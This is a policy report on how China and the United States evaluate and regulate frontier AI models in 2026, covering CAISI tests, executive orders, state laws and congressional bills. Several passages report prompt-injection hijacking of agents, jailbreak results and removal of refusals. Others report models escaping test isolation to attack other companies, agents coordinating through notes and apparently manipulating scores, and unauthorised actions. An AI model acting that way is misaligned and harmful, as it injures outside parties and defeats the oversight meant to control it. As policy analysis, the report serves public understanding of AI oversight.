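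CAISI tried to hijack agents by hiding malicious instructions in the material they were working on. Agents built on R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model at the time, were on average 12 times as likely to follow those instructions as agents built on American frontier models. In simulations, hijacked agents sent phishing emails and ran malware. CAISI also tested the models with a common jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around a model's refusals. R1-0528 then answered 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

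CAISI ran DeepSeek's weights on its own servers, without any filters that DeepSeek might add to its own service. This is the right way to test for misuse, because an attacker can also download the weights and run them without filters. The results are less relevant to a customer deciding whether to use DeepSeek's app.

On censorship, CAISI found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models. Like China's security assessment, this is a test of content, but the desired answers are reversed. Refusing to discuss Tiananmen can help a model pass the Chinese assessment but counts against it in an American evaluation. The finding is useful mainly to people who want accurate answers about Chinese politics.

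### GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), one of two evaluations from July 2026, found that the model's overall ability matched that of GPT-5.2, released six months before it, and that its hacking ability matched that of Opus 4.6, released four months before it. A single figure for the Chinese lag would therefore not show that the gap was smaller in hacking, the area that most concerns American security officials.

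GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 questions with a clearly malicious purpose, and public jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed. But when the testers asked it to develop working attacks on a browser component over many steps, without saying they meant harm, it never refused. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models did, though less often than other Chinese models. None of 31 public hijacking attacks succeeded against it, a marked improvement on the DeepSeek results of 2025.

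CAISI calls its misuse results a lower bound because it tested GLM-5.2 without removing the model's trained refusals. Someone running the model on their own hardware could remove those refusals. Under the standard Tse and colleagues propose, a full assessment would have started by removing them.

The test of Moonshot's Kimi K3 came closer to a pre-deployment review. Moonshot offered the model as an online service on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. The UK AI Security Institute (the British government's testing body) and CAISI released joint results on 23 July, four days before that deadline. They could run only some of their tests because of the way Moonshot hosted the model.

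According to UK AISI and CAISI's *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), K3 was better at hacking than GLM-5.2 but much worse than the best American models. In an attack on a simulated company network, K3 got about halfway through on average, while the best American models got nearly to the end. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks.

K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. With so few attempts, its true success rate could be anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. The network also had no defenders and was deliberately built with a way in, so the result applies to small, poorly protected systems. The result is still more serious than anything in Shanghai AI Laboratory's first report, which put every model below the yellow line for cyberattacks.

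Chinese developers also have to worry about containment. Last Week in AI reported that over July and August 2026, models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Moonshot reached the live internet during evaluations that should have isolated them. Three of the four attacked other companies' systems. When TC260 warned in September about models breaking out of tests, a Chinese model, Moonshot's, had already done so.

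### What Chinese developers disclose

Z.ai reported coding scores for GLM-5.2 but, according to CAISI, published no results on hacking, agent security or safeguards. NVIDIA's version of the Kimi K3 model card lists the size and collection method of the training data as undisclosed, along with how Moonshot collected its test data. Chinese companies may have given regulators more information in their filings, but outside researchers cannot check those filings.

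Some developers have become more open about their models' hacking abilities as the models have improved. In August 2026 Z.ai reported that GLM-5.3 had beaten Anthropic's Mythos 5 on a leading cybersecurity benchmark, according to Semafor's *New Chinese model adds to AI competition* (2026). The model had also found flaws in the Linux kernel and in widely used VMware and Apache software. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) adds that Z.ai offered to scan open-source projects for bugs and acknowledged that it could not control how people used the weights.

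*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai delayed publishing those weights because of the cybersecurity risk. Z.ai first let vetted security partners evaluate the model in controlled settings, then widened access, and published the full weights only after completing its safety evaluations. This is the clearest public case of a dangerous capability changing how a Chinese company released a model. The company made the decision itself, and no outside tester had the power to require it.

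Moonshot tried to weaken Kimi K3.1 Pro's hacking ability by removing cyberattack material from its training. The model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5% to 81%, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (October 2026). The previous model had scored 33%, so the filtering removed only about a sixth of the gain the new model would otherwise have made.

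Tse and colleagues consider filtering training data one of the most durable defences for open-weight models, because a user cannot easily restore knowledge that a model never learned. But a user can supply the missing information in a prompt or let the model search for it. Hacking knowledge is especially hard to filter out, because a model that is good at programming and reasoning can work out much of what was removed.

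Chinese developers also publish safety information in research papers. DeepSeek submitted its R1 model for peer review at the journal *Nature*, which Tse and colleagues cite as good practice. Peer review can catch poor methods, but the paper came out in September 2025, eight months after DeepSeek released the weights.

### How the companies' safety policies compare

A frontier safety policy sets out which capabilities a developer considers dangerous, how it will test for them and what it will do if a model has them. By December 2025 twelve companies had published one, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). The list includes companies from South Korea, Canada and the United Arab Emirates, but none from China. The Chinese developer Zhipu was among the companies that promised such a policy at the Seoul AI summit in May 2024.

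The Future of Life Institute, an American group that campaigns for stronger AI regulation, grades companies on their safety practices. These are some of the grades in its *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July:

| Company | Overall | Risk assessment | Safety framework | Current harms | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | B- | B- | B+ |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | C+ | C | B- |
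| Google DeepMind | C | C+ | C | C | B- |
| Meta | D+ | D+ | C- | D- | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- | F | D- | C- | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | F | D- | C- | D |
| xAI | F | D- | D | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F | F | F | D- | D- |

The three leading American companies are well ahead, especially on risk assessment, where all three Chinese companies fail. But xAI, which is also American, has a lower overall grade than Z.ai and Alibaba. Those two also beat Meta on current harms, the category closest to what Chinese regulators check.

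The grades reflect the institute's judgement and reward public disclosure, so a company that tests thoroughly but publishes little will score badly. Even so, the American companies' published tests are much more detailed, and Chinese developers have published little that is comparable. For example, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) describes one American company's biology testing, which included practical laboratory problems, comparisons with human experts and an outside evaluation of virology skills.

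American companies also have stronger reasons to publish. The Future of Life Institute found that five of them issued or updated fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached in the United States and the European Union. China does not require companies to publish a policy on dangerous capabilities.

The November 2026 framework from Concordia and Z.ai partly fills the gap. It recommends releasing the weights of green-zone models, limiting or staging the release of yellow-zone models and suspending the release of red-zone ones. It also calls for worst-case tests in which evaluators retrain a model to bring out its most dangerous abilities. However, these recommendations are for developers in general, and the framework does not commit Z.ai to following them. Its list of risks leaves out loss of control because Concordia and Z.ai found no substantial evidence that publishing weights increases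 that risk.

A published policy also depends on the company's willingness to keep it. The Future of Life Institute gave Anthropic the highest grade for its framework but urged it to reverse a 2026 revision that had weakened its commitments to pause development. The institute also found that some American frameworks lack numerical thresholds, independent audits or a clear statement of who makes the final decision.

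## How does the US government review a model before release?

An American developer can give the federal government early access to a model in two ways. Since 2024, companies have signed testing agreements with CAISI or its predecessor, the AI Safety Institute. Since August 2026, developers of the most powerful models have also been able to submit them to a White House review that focuses on hacking ability. Both are voluntary, and neither lets reviewers block a release.

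### From the 2024 agreements to CAISI

The Biden administration created the AI Safety Institute inside NIST after the president's 2023 executive order on AI. In August 2024 the institute announced its first agreements, under which OpenAI and Anthropic would give it access to major new models before and after release, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. That November, the UK's AI Security Institute announced that British and American testers had jointly evaluated Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release.

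Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned the institute into CAISI in June 2025. In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, he complained of "censorship and regulations" justified in the name of national security. CAISI continued to sign agreements and test unreleased models, so its work changed less than his language suggests. But its new mandate was to focus on "demonstrable risks" such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, whereas the 2024 agreements had covered "a range of risk areas". The new list does not include loss of control, although the words "such as" mean the list is not exhaustive.

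On 5 May 2026, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had also renegotiated its earlier agreements to fit the Trump administration's priorities, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, or about two a month since the first agreements. That total appears to include tests of models already on the market, so it doesn't show how many models CAISI had reviewed before release.

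### What a CAISI evaluation involves

The developer first gives testers access to the model, which can go well beyond what paying customers get. The UK's AI Security Institute, which has worked with CAISI on OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems, reports that both companies shared non-public tools and details of their safeguards. Testers who know how a filter works can look directly for its weak points.

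A thorough review needs one version of the model with weakened safeguards, to show what it can do, and another with its safeguards in place, to show whether an attacker could get past them. A model that is only moderately good at hacking might be easier to misuse than one that is very good at it.

Experts from other agencies can take part in the tests, and they give regular feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group CAISI convenes on AI and national security. The agreements also allow tests in classified settings, which matters most for weapons because a tester may need secret information to judge whether the model's answer is correct.

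The cyber tests resemble those CAISI ran on Chinese models, with hacking puzzles and simulated networks. For chemistry, CAISI has a new test called DualChem, developed with the data company Scale AI. It has 600 expert-written questions on subjects such as designing molecules and synthesising compounds, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. Most earlier chemistry tests asked for something openly harmful, but DualChem's questions are ambiguous because a chemist could use the same procedure to make a useful material or a dangerous one.

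Scale tested about 30 frontier models on the questions. The models were generally about 50% accurate, and the best reached about 67%. They usually answered even when they recognised that a question had a dangerous use. The researchers had expected models to refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit low, but found no such pattern. Scale keeps the questions private so that developers cannot train their models on them.

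At the end of a CAISI evaluation, the developer receives findings rather than a certificate or pass mark, and it decides what to do about them. For example, according to CyberScoop, work with NIST uncovered two previously unknown flaws affecting OpenAI's agent. A skilled attacker could have used them to control the computer the agent was working on and impersonate the user on other websites. OpenAI's engineers at first dismissed the flaws as "useless" because of other protections, but researchers then found that an attacker could exploit them by adding a known technique for hijacking AI systems.

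### Mythos and the change of policy

Until 2026, the Trump administration mostly left AI developers alone. In April, Anthropic announced that it would first give Mythos only to selected partners, who could use it to strengthen their defences before more people had access (CBS News, *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). The UK's AI Security Institute tested a preview of Mythos that month and found a significant improvement in simulated multi-step attacks.

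Mythos created a practical problem for the government because whoever first gets a model that can find flaws in widely used software has an advantage, and Anthropic alone was deciding who that would be. Officials also worried that such models could help someone develop biological weapons, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*.

The White House drafted an executive order with a 90-day review period. Tech Jack Solutions describes the review as mandatory, while Gizmodo mentions only its length. Trump cancelled the signing on 21 May. He said he did not want the government to slow innovation, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. On 2 June he signed a weaker version with a voluntary review of up to 30 days, though some accounts wrongly date the order to 21 May.

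A week later, officials told CAISI to pause its public reports on models while the government carried out the order. Gizmodo, citing the Wall Street Journal, names National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross as one of those officials. Some people in the administration thought the order gave work that CAISI was already doing to a new group.

### The testing incidents

After the June order, it became public that models under test had entered outside companies' systems. These cases cannot have been the reason for the order, but they made the promised review seem more urgent.

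The causes differed. OpenAI traced its breach of Hugging Face to early May, when agents struggling with their assigned tasks began leaving notes for one another. The agents then shared partial results and divided up the work, according to *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026). Meta's model got onto the internet because a testing contractor had set up the environment incorrectly, and the contractor said the same kind of mistake caused Anthropic's incidents.

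The UK government's AI Security Institute also counted 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations during its July evaluations, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The institute had deliberately given the models internet access and switched off important safeguards. It said the actions came from a few connected behaviours, so they were not 19 separate incidents.

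These events exposed a risk in dangerous-capability evaluations. To learn what a model can do, testers remove its safeguards and give it tools, but an escape would do the most damage under these conditions.

NIST, the NSA and CISA responded on 16 October with ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or test AI agents. According to the National Law Review, the agencies advise developers to give agents as little access as possible, route their network traffic through a monitored gateway and prepare ways to shut them down quickly. They also advise developers to expect agents to frequently find and exploit mistakes in the test environment. The agencies define a "near-miss" as an event that could easily have become a control incident but did not.

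The agencies' definition of a control incident covers an agent that departs from its task on its own initiative, but not one that follows an attacker's hidden instructions, because in that case someone did instruct the agent. Investigators may need detailed records to tell which happened.

### Executive Order 14409, section by section

According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the June order treats AI as both a strategic asset and a new means of attack.

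**Section 1** sets out the policy. The White House promises to work with industry on security and rejects "overly burdensome regulation".

**Section 2**, the longest, covers the country's defences rather than model testing. Most of its deadlines are 30 days. The Pentagon and the committee that oversees national security systems must prioritise protecting their networks. CISA must issue directives to civilian agencies and make it easier for rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities to get security tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate. The Treasury must set up a clearinghouse with industry to coordinate the search for software flaws, confirm any that are found and help distribute patches.

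These provisions help explain why the government wants early access to powerful models. Attackers and defenders can use the same model to find flaws, so defenders need it early enough to fix those flaws before attackers exploit them.

**Section 3** creates the review and gives agencies 60 days, until 1 August, to design it. It has three parts.

The agencies must develop a classified way of measuring models' "advanced cyber capabilities" and set a threshold. Before deciding which models are covered, the NSA's director must consult the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and CISA's director. Officials may share the assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate". A developer that doesn't know the threshold can't tell whether its model is covered, so the order lets it ask the government during development.

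The agencies must also design a voluntary framework under which a developer can give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before the developer plans to release it to "other trusted partners". Many news reports instead describe this as 30 days before public release. If a company planned to give its partners a model on 1 October and release it to the public on 1 November, the government could have access from 1 September, two months before the public. The 30 days are a maximum, so a three-day review would satisfy the order.

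The developer and the government choose the trusted partners together to promote "secure innovation" and protect critical infrastructure. The order does not specify who qualifies.

The clause that rules out mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits limits only what officials can do under Section 3. They keep their powers under other laws, such as export controls, and Congress could still pass a licensing law.

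Section 4 directs the Attorney General to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers, under existing laws on identity fraud, computer crime and wire fraud. It targets criminals who direct an AI system, so it would apply awkwardly to an agent that broke into a company during a test without anyone asking it to.

**Section 5** contains standard legal provisions. Agencies must work within their existing budgets, and the order does not give anyone the right to sue the government over it.

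The order sets no pass mark and does not specify what happens after a bad result. It does not require the developer to fix anything, delay the release or tell the public.

### GPT-5.6, before the framework existed

In late June, before it had finished the framework, the administration asked OpenAI to limit the launch of GPT-5.6, and the government was to approve access customer by customer (Stan, 2026, *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release*). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees that this was not the company's "preferred long term model", according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026).

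By 10 July OpenAI had announced a wide release, and Altman had called the process "very productive". Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman, saw "far too much confusion" in it, according to Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation* (2026). Both may be right, since a company in daily contact with officials could find the process helpful while everyone else did not know the rules.

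The word "voluntary" can also be misleading. The June order gave officials no power to hold back GPT-5.6, but OpenAI still agreed to limit it. A company may cooperate because it wants federal contracts, or because it expects harsher treatment if it refuses. NIST also lists an agreement under which CAISI helps evaluate AI that federal agencies are buying, which gives developers another reason to stay on good terms with CAISI.

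### What is known about the August framework

The White House finished the framework by its deadline and went through it with developers on 4 August. The companies included OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, according to *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026). Those present agreed to the arrangement, Nolan reports, but the White House did not plan to publish the framework. The public knows about it mainly through people who attended the meetings or heard about them, many of whom spoke to Axios for *Scoop* (2026).

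| Question | What people familiar with the framework say |
|---|---|
| Which models does it cover? | Closed models with "state-of-the-art" abilities that pose national-security risks |
| At what stage? | As close to public release as possible |
| For how long? | Up to 30 days |
| Who carries out the review? | Officials from several agencies |
| How do they protect the model? | Secure storage, detailed access logs and limits on employees' access |
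| Who are the trusted partners? | Unknown, including whether foreign governments can qualify |
| What result would justify a delay? | Unknown |

The framework apparently does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national-security risk". The NSA's secret threshold may be workable for the largest developers, which can ask whether their models are covered. It is less helpful to a smaller company that wants to know whether a model it will finish next year is likely to qualify. Many companies with less advanced models will probably fall outside the framework.

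When officials review a nearly finished model, they test something close to what the public will get. But the developer has little time to fix a serious problem and may already have promised a launch date. Its staff may also have been using the model for months. Several of the summer's incidents happened during testing, so a review just before launch would have come too late to prevent them.

The limits on employees' access could partly address this. Nolan takes them to mean that a company would have to restrict its own staff's use of the model during the review. If so, the framework would affect companies' internal use of unreleased models, which the June order does not mention. But the restriction would last a month at most, and it is unclear from the reports whether it applies to every employee.

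The framework leaves out open-weight models and says that nothing in it should restrict them after release. Some companies that publish weights are relieved, while others fear that customers will prefer closed models that seem to have government approval.

### Which models have gone through review

Neither the government nor the companies have to say which models they have reviewed, so the public record is patchy.

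| Model | Release in 2026 | What is public about the US review |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | Limited at first; wide release announced by 10 July | Officials were to approve early customers; the framework was not yet ready |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 1 September, to approved partners | American testers had early access |
| GPT-6 Astra | Early September | OpenAI confirms that the administration reviewed it |
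| Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna | 22 September | The White House reportedly wanted to test them before British officials did |

The clearest case is GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI (2026) describes as its first model to reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability under its own safety policy. Altman confirmed that the administration had reviewed Astra and said of the voluntary process, "we of course did it", according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Astra*. OpenAI released the model soon afterwards. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* that the review explicitly has no role in clearing models for release. Astra's review therefore does not mean that officials considered it safe.

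In September the Office of the National Cyber Director asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share their new models with the UK AI Security Institute until American officials had tested them. A senior US official said this had been "our policy with every new frontier model", according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. If so, the government expects to see all the leading American models first, even though the framework is voluntary. The remark does not show that officials completed a review of each one. The British institute had tested Astra before its release, so the policy did not always keep British testers out.

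In October the administration dropped the request. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026) reports that developers can again give the British early access without getting into trouble with Washington. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* reports that the institute was by then testing Google's Gemini 4 Argon and other new models. Asked whether the arrangement would last, Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said a country relying on other people's technology had to be "clear-eyed".

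The change also matters to Americans, because the British institute has a much larger budget than CAISI and more freedom to publish. It can find problems that a small American team might miss, and its results are harder for the White House to keep quiet.

### What the government has disclosed since September

By 10 September the White House had not published the framework or said when it might, and there is no public sign that it has done so since. CAISI has continued to release guidance on methods, including the October practices and a draft on measuring uplift. In July it also published results on two Chinese models, despite the June instruction to pause. But the government no longer publishes its findings on new American models.

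The Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) reports that Congress began asking in August why CAISI had stopped publishing its findings. The administration also hired a director for the centre in April and fired him within days, and his successor resigned after a few months.

In October the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. They would report to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, head of the White House science office. A White House official blamed the move on poor coordination with the Commerce Department. Critics told the Associated Press that political staff might now change or soften the centre's findings to suit the technology industry. Others thought closer access to the president could bring the centre more influence and money. Outsiders will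 find it hard to tell which is happening unless the centre's results are published.

### Should the review be secret?

Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that wants stronger federal rules, argues that a rulebook cannot protect the public if only technology companies know what is in it. The Center for Democracy and Technology has asked the White House to release the rulebook. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) also objects to a system that relies on trust in institutions instead of evidence that others can check.

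The government's main defence is that some of the work must be secret. If the NSA published its hacking tests, developers could train models to do well on them, or to do badly on purpose. Foreign governments would also learn which kinds of attack most concern American officials, and perhaps which ones the United States can already carry out.

This justifies hiding the tests but only weakly supports hiding the rest of the framework. The order classifies the benchmarking process and the threshold, but not the framework itself. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports that a White House official acknowledged the difference but said that unclassified material was not necessarily something "to broadcast" to everyone. The government could publish the deadlines, the agencies involved, the rules for choosing partners and a list of reviewed models without revealing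 any test questions. China does something similar in its security assessment, where the pass marks are published but applicants cannot see the official test questions.

A Semafor columnist defends the secrecy by arguing that the review's real purpose is to give officials a head start on new offensive and defensive hacking abilities, which any government would want to keep private. The columnist adds that the government is not hiding a reliable safety test, because nobody has one yet. This account is plausible and fits the text of the order well. It also implies that people should not treat a reviewed model as certified.

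### Is it too narrow?

The order's benchmarks cover only hacking, so a model that was mediocre at hacking but unusually helpful to someone making a pathogen might never become a covered frontier model. In September, Anthropic reported shutting down several potential attempts by scientists to use Claude for research that could have led to biological weapons.

Federal testing covers more risks than the order does. CAISI still tests for biological and chemical risks under its own agreements, and the Energy Department tests for nuclear risks. But those tests have less political support than a review run from the White House.

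Starting with hacking also makes practical sense because early warning is unusually valuable there. If a model finds a flaw in hospital software, the supplier can write a patch within days or weeks. Thirty days' notice of a model that could help design a pathogen would be much less useful, because nobody can develop and distribute a vaccine in that time. But early warning helps only if defenders can act on it. A rural hospital with one IT worker may not install a patch before the public release, and Gottheimer has questioned whether CISA has enough staff and technology to help, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*.

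The lack of a known test for loss of control is harder to defend. The summer's incidents involved agents doing things nobody had asked them to do, and a score for hacking ability does not measure how likely that is. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, told the Associated Press that there is still no standard way to test how safely agents act in the real world. Evaluators used to check only the result, such as whether an agent had booked the right flight. To find serious mistakes, they need to look at every step the agent took.

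### Does it matter that companies can refuse?

Gottheimer thinks voluntary testing cannot replace national-security oversight, and he has introduced a bill to make NSA reviews compulsory. But Adam Thierer of the free-market R Street Institute calls the current arrangement a "de facto licensing regime" made in private, and he expects it to be more arbitrary than Biden's policy.

Their criticisms are compatible. A large developer may feel unable to refuse, as the GPT-5.6 case suggests, but the public has no guarantee that it will agree. Written rules with legal force could give companies more certainty and the public more protection, but they would take longer to pass and to change than the current framework, which the administration designed in 60 days. Filing a model in Beijing takes about two months on average, twice as long as the longest review under the American order.

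OpenAI has argued for both more and less government involvement. In June, Altman opposed any requirement for government approval before release but asked Congress for more money for federal testing (Reuters, *OpenAI's Altman to urge US lawmakers not to require AI model approvals*, 2026). By 9 September, Lehane was calling on OpenAI's behalf for mandatory national safety requirements based on what models can do (*The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, 2026). The two positions are consistent if OpenAI would accept compulsory tests but not a government veto. It currently faces neither tests it must take nor a veto, and a developer that expected a bad result could skip the review without telling anyone.

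## What do state laws, audits and pending bills add in the United States?

Three states have passed binding laws for frontier AI developers. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect at the start of 2027. All three make developers publish safety information and report serious incidents, but none requires state approval before a company releases a model. Six companies have also made safety promises to the White House. Congress is considering much stricter bills, including one that would require government approval for each advanced model.

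### What the three states require

SB 53 covers any developer that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The heaviest duties fall on "large" developers, those with more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, from FPF, a Washington think tank on data policy, notes that revenue matters only for this second group. A small company with a model above the computing threshold therefore still has some duties.

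SB 53 requires developers to publish a report on a new frontier model's intended uses and restrictions when they release it. Large developers must also summarize their assessment of catastrophic risks and explain how much outside evaluators were involved. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Developers can publish the report on launch day, so the state has no set period to examine the model before release.

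Large developers must also send California's emergency services office regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally. This is one of the few duties in either country that apply to models the public cannot use.

Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the same office within 15 days, or alert the authorities within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. According to FPF, state law generally counts an incident only if it causes actual harm, such as an injury, but it also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring. OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face injured nobody and began during a test, but OpenAI might still have had to report it in California if the agents' attempts to manipulate their scores counted as that kind of deception.

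New York's deadline is much shorter, at 72 hours. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026), the state has already opened registration for large developers and can fine them up to $1 million for a first violation. California's maximum is also $1 million per violation. That is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company with revenue of $500 million, so bad publicity may be the greater deterrent.

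Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026) describes Illinois's SB 315 as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. The audits begin in 2028, and a leading developer may have replaced its current models several times by then.

In 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a California bill that would have gone further. It would have prohibited the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm, according to a legislative committee's *SB 53 APCP Analysis* (2025). It would also have required safeguards and outside audits, and created a Board of Frontier Models to oversee developers.

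The White House has tried to stop similar laws elsewhere. In February 2026 it told the Utah Senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to a bill with many of the same duties as SB 53, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The bill had cleared a House committee without dissent but died in the Senate. Its Republican sponsor, Doug Fiefia, still unseated a sitting state senator later, with almost 70% of the primary vote.

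### Who decides whether a model is safe enough?

SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a safety framework and follow it, but the company chooses most of the thresholds.

For example, Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, as Flynn and colleagues described it in September 2025, defines "critical capability levels" at which a model could cause severe harm without precautions. One such level might concern serious help with a cyberattack. The company tests for early signs that a model is approaching a level. If the model reaches it, staff prepare a safety case, a detailed argument that safeguards have made the risk manageable. Google's own governance body then decides whether the argument is good enough to release the model.

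A company can therefore release a model that crosses a threshold, as long as it satisfies itself that its safeguards are adequate. OpenAI's decision to release GPT-6 Astra despite its "Critical" rating for hacking may have been reasonable, but no outside body had to agree with it.

SB 53 gives these company policies some legal force, because a large developer that breaks its own framework can face a fine. But the developer can also rewrite the framework, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The threat of a fine could also discourage companies from making precise promises, since a vague commitment is harder to break. In *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), John Bailey of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, nevertheless considers mandatory transparency the right starting point, arguing that AI changes too quickly for more prescriptive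 rules to keep up.

### What companies promised the White House

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed on 29 September 2026, has four layers of protection:

- technical controls on the models
- an internal team that monitors their safety
- an external auditor
- an independent committee of the company's board that reviews compliance

The accord's signatories are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI. The accord originally had no deadlines, but in early December the companies agreed on some with the Super Intelligence Force, a federal task force chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence.

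Each company is to set up its monitoring team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls by 31 December 2026. By 31 January 2027, it should have minimum internal standards for those controls and will "aim" to hold a meeting of the board committee, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

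A company could therefore meet the December deadline by signing a contract. Each company chooses its own auditor, and without a common test method, two auditors could reach different conclusions about equally dangerous models. Still, an auditor with good access might find problems that the company had missed or ignored.

President Trump rejected new federal rules and called the accord "morally binding", according to ASPI's *Trump backs AI self-policing as Australia moves to mandate incident reports* (2026). The accord creates no penalty for a company that misses a deadline. Microsoft and Amazon, which also develop AI models, have not signed it.

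### What the bills in Congress would change

Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act, the first of the three main House and Senate proposals, in July 2026. It uses the same computing threshold as SB 53 and places more duties on companies that spend more. For example, a developer with $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI spending over three years would have to register, publish a safety framework and undergo an annual audit, according to *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, an analysis on the online forum LessWrong.

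A new Commerce Department official would license the auditing organisations. The commerce secretary could suspend or restrict a company's AI development if there were an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). This is an emergency power, so a company could normally release a model without permission.

Trahan has since revised the bill, which would now expand incident reporting and add audits of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes by the end of November, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

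Two stronger proposals followed in early December. Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy published a draft of the SAFE AI Act, and Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act. The table draws mainly on a comparison in *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), from the AI newsletter Transformer.

| Bill | Who tests? | When? | Who may block a model? |
|---|---|---|---|
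| FRONTIER Act, revised | Licensed independent organisations | Through periodic audits | The Commerce Department, if the danger is serious enough |
| SAFE AI Act, draft | Government evaluators inside the companies | Before internal use and before release | The commerce secretary |
| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | Before release | A new Commerce regulator, by refusing approval |

The MONITOR Act comes closest to China's system because it would require developers to get approval before launch. Hashim and colleagues say it would in effect formalise the Trump administration's current approach. Their description fits the customer-by-customer launch of GPT-5.6 fairly well, but the June executive order explicitly rules out a licensing requirement.

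The SAFE AI Act would apply earlier than either of the others, since evaluators would test a model before the company's own staff could deploy it. Models would have to meet government safety standards. CAISI could also limit how quickly a company increased its models' capabilities and require "meaningful human oversight" of AI research. Hashim and colleagues conclude that the oversight requirement would let CAISI ban fully automated AI research.

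The draft would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. This could help a company in Hugging Face's position, because the company would not have to wait for regulators to decide whether a breach was serious enough to punish.

Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect after 18 months, but the emergency power to halt a model would apply almost immediately. That is a long delay for this industry, but CAISI is small and would need much of that time to write standards and find evaluators for every leading developer.

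None of the three bills would override stronger state laws, which is a recent change. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that a Senate draft in September combined a power to block unsafe models with a provision overriding state AI laws. The original FRONTIER Act would also have replaced the frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois, Trahan's office told Saxena (2026) in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*. Rep. Sara Jacobs calls the SAFE AI Act "a floor – not a ceiling" in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026).

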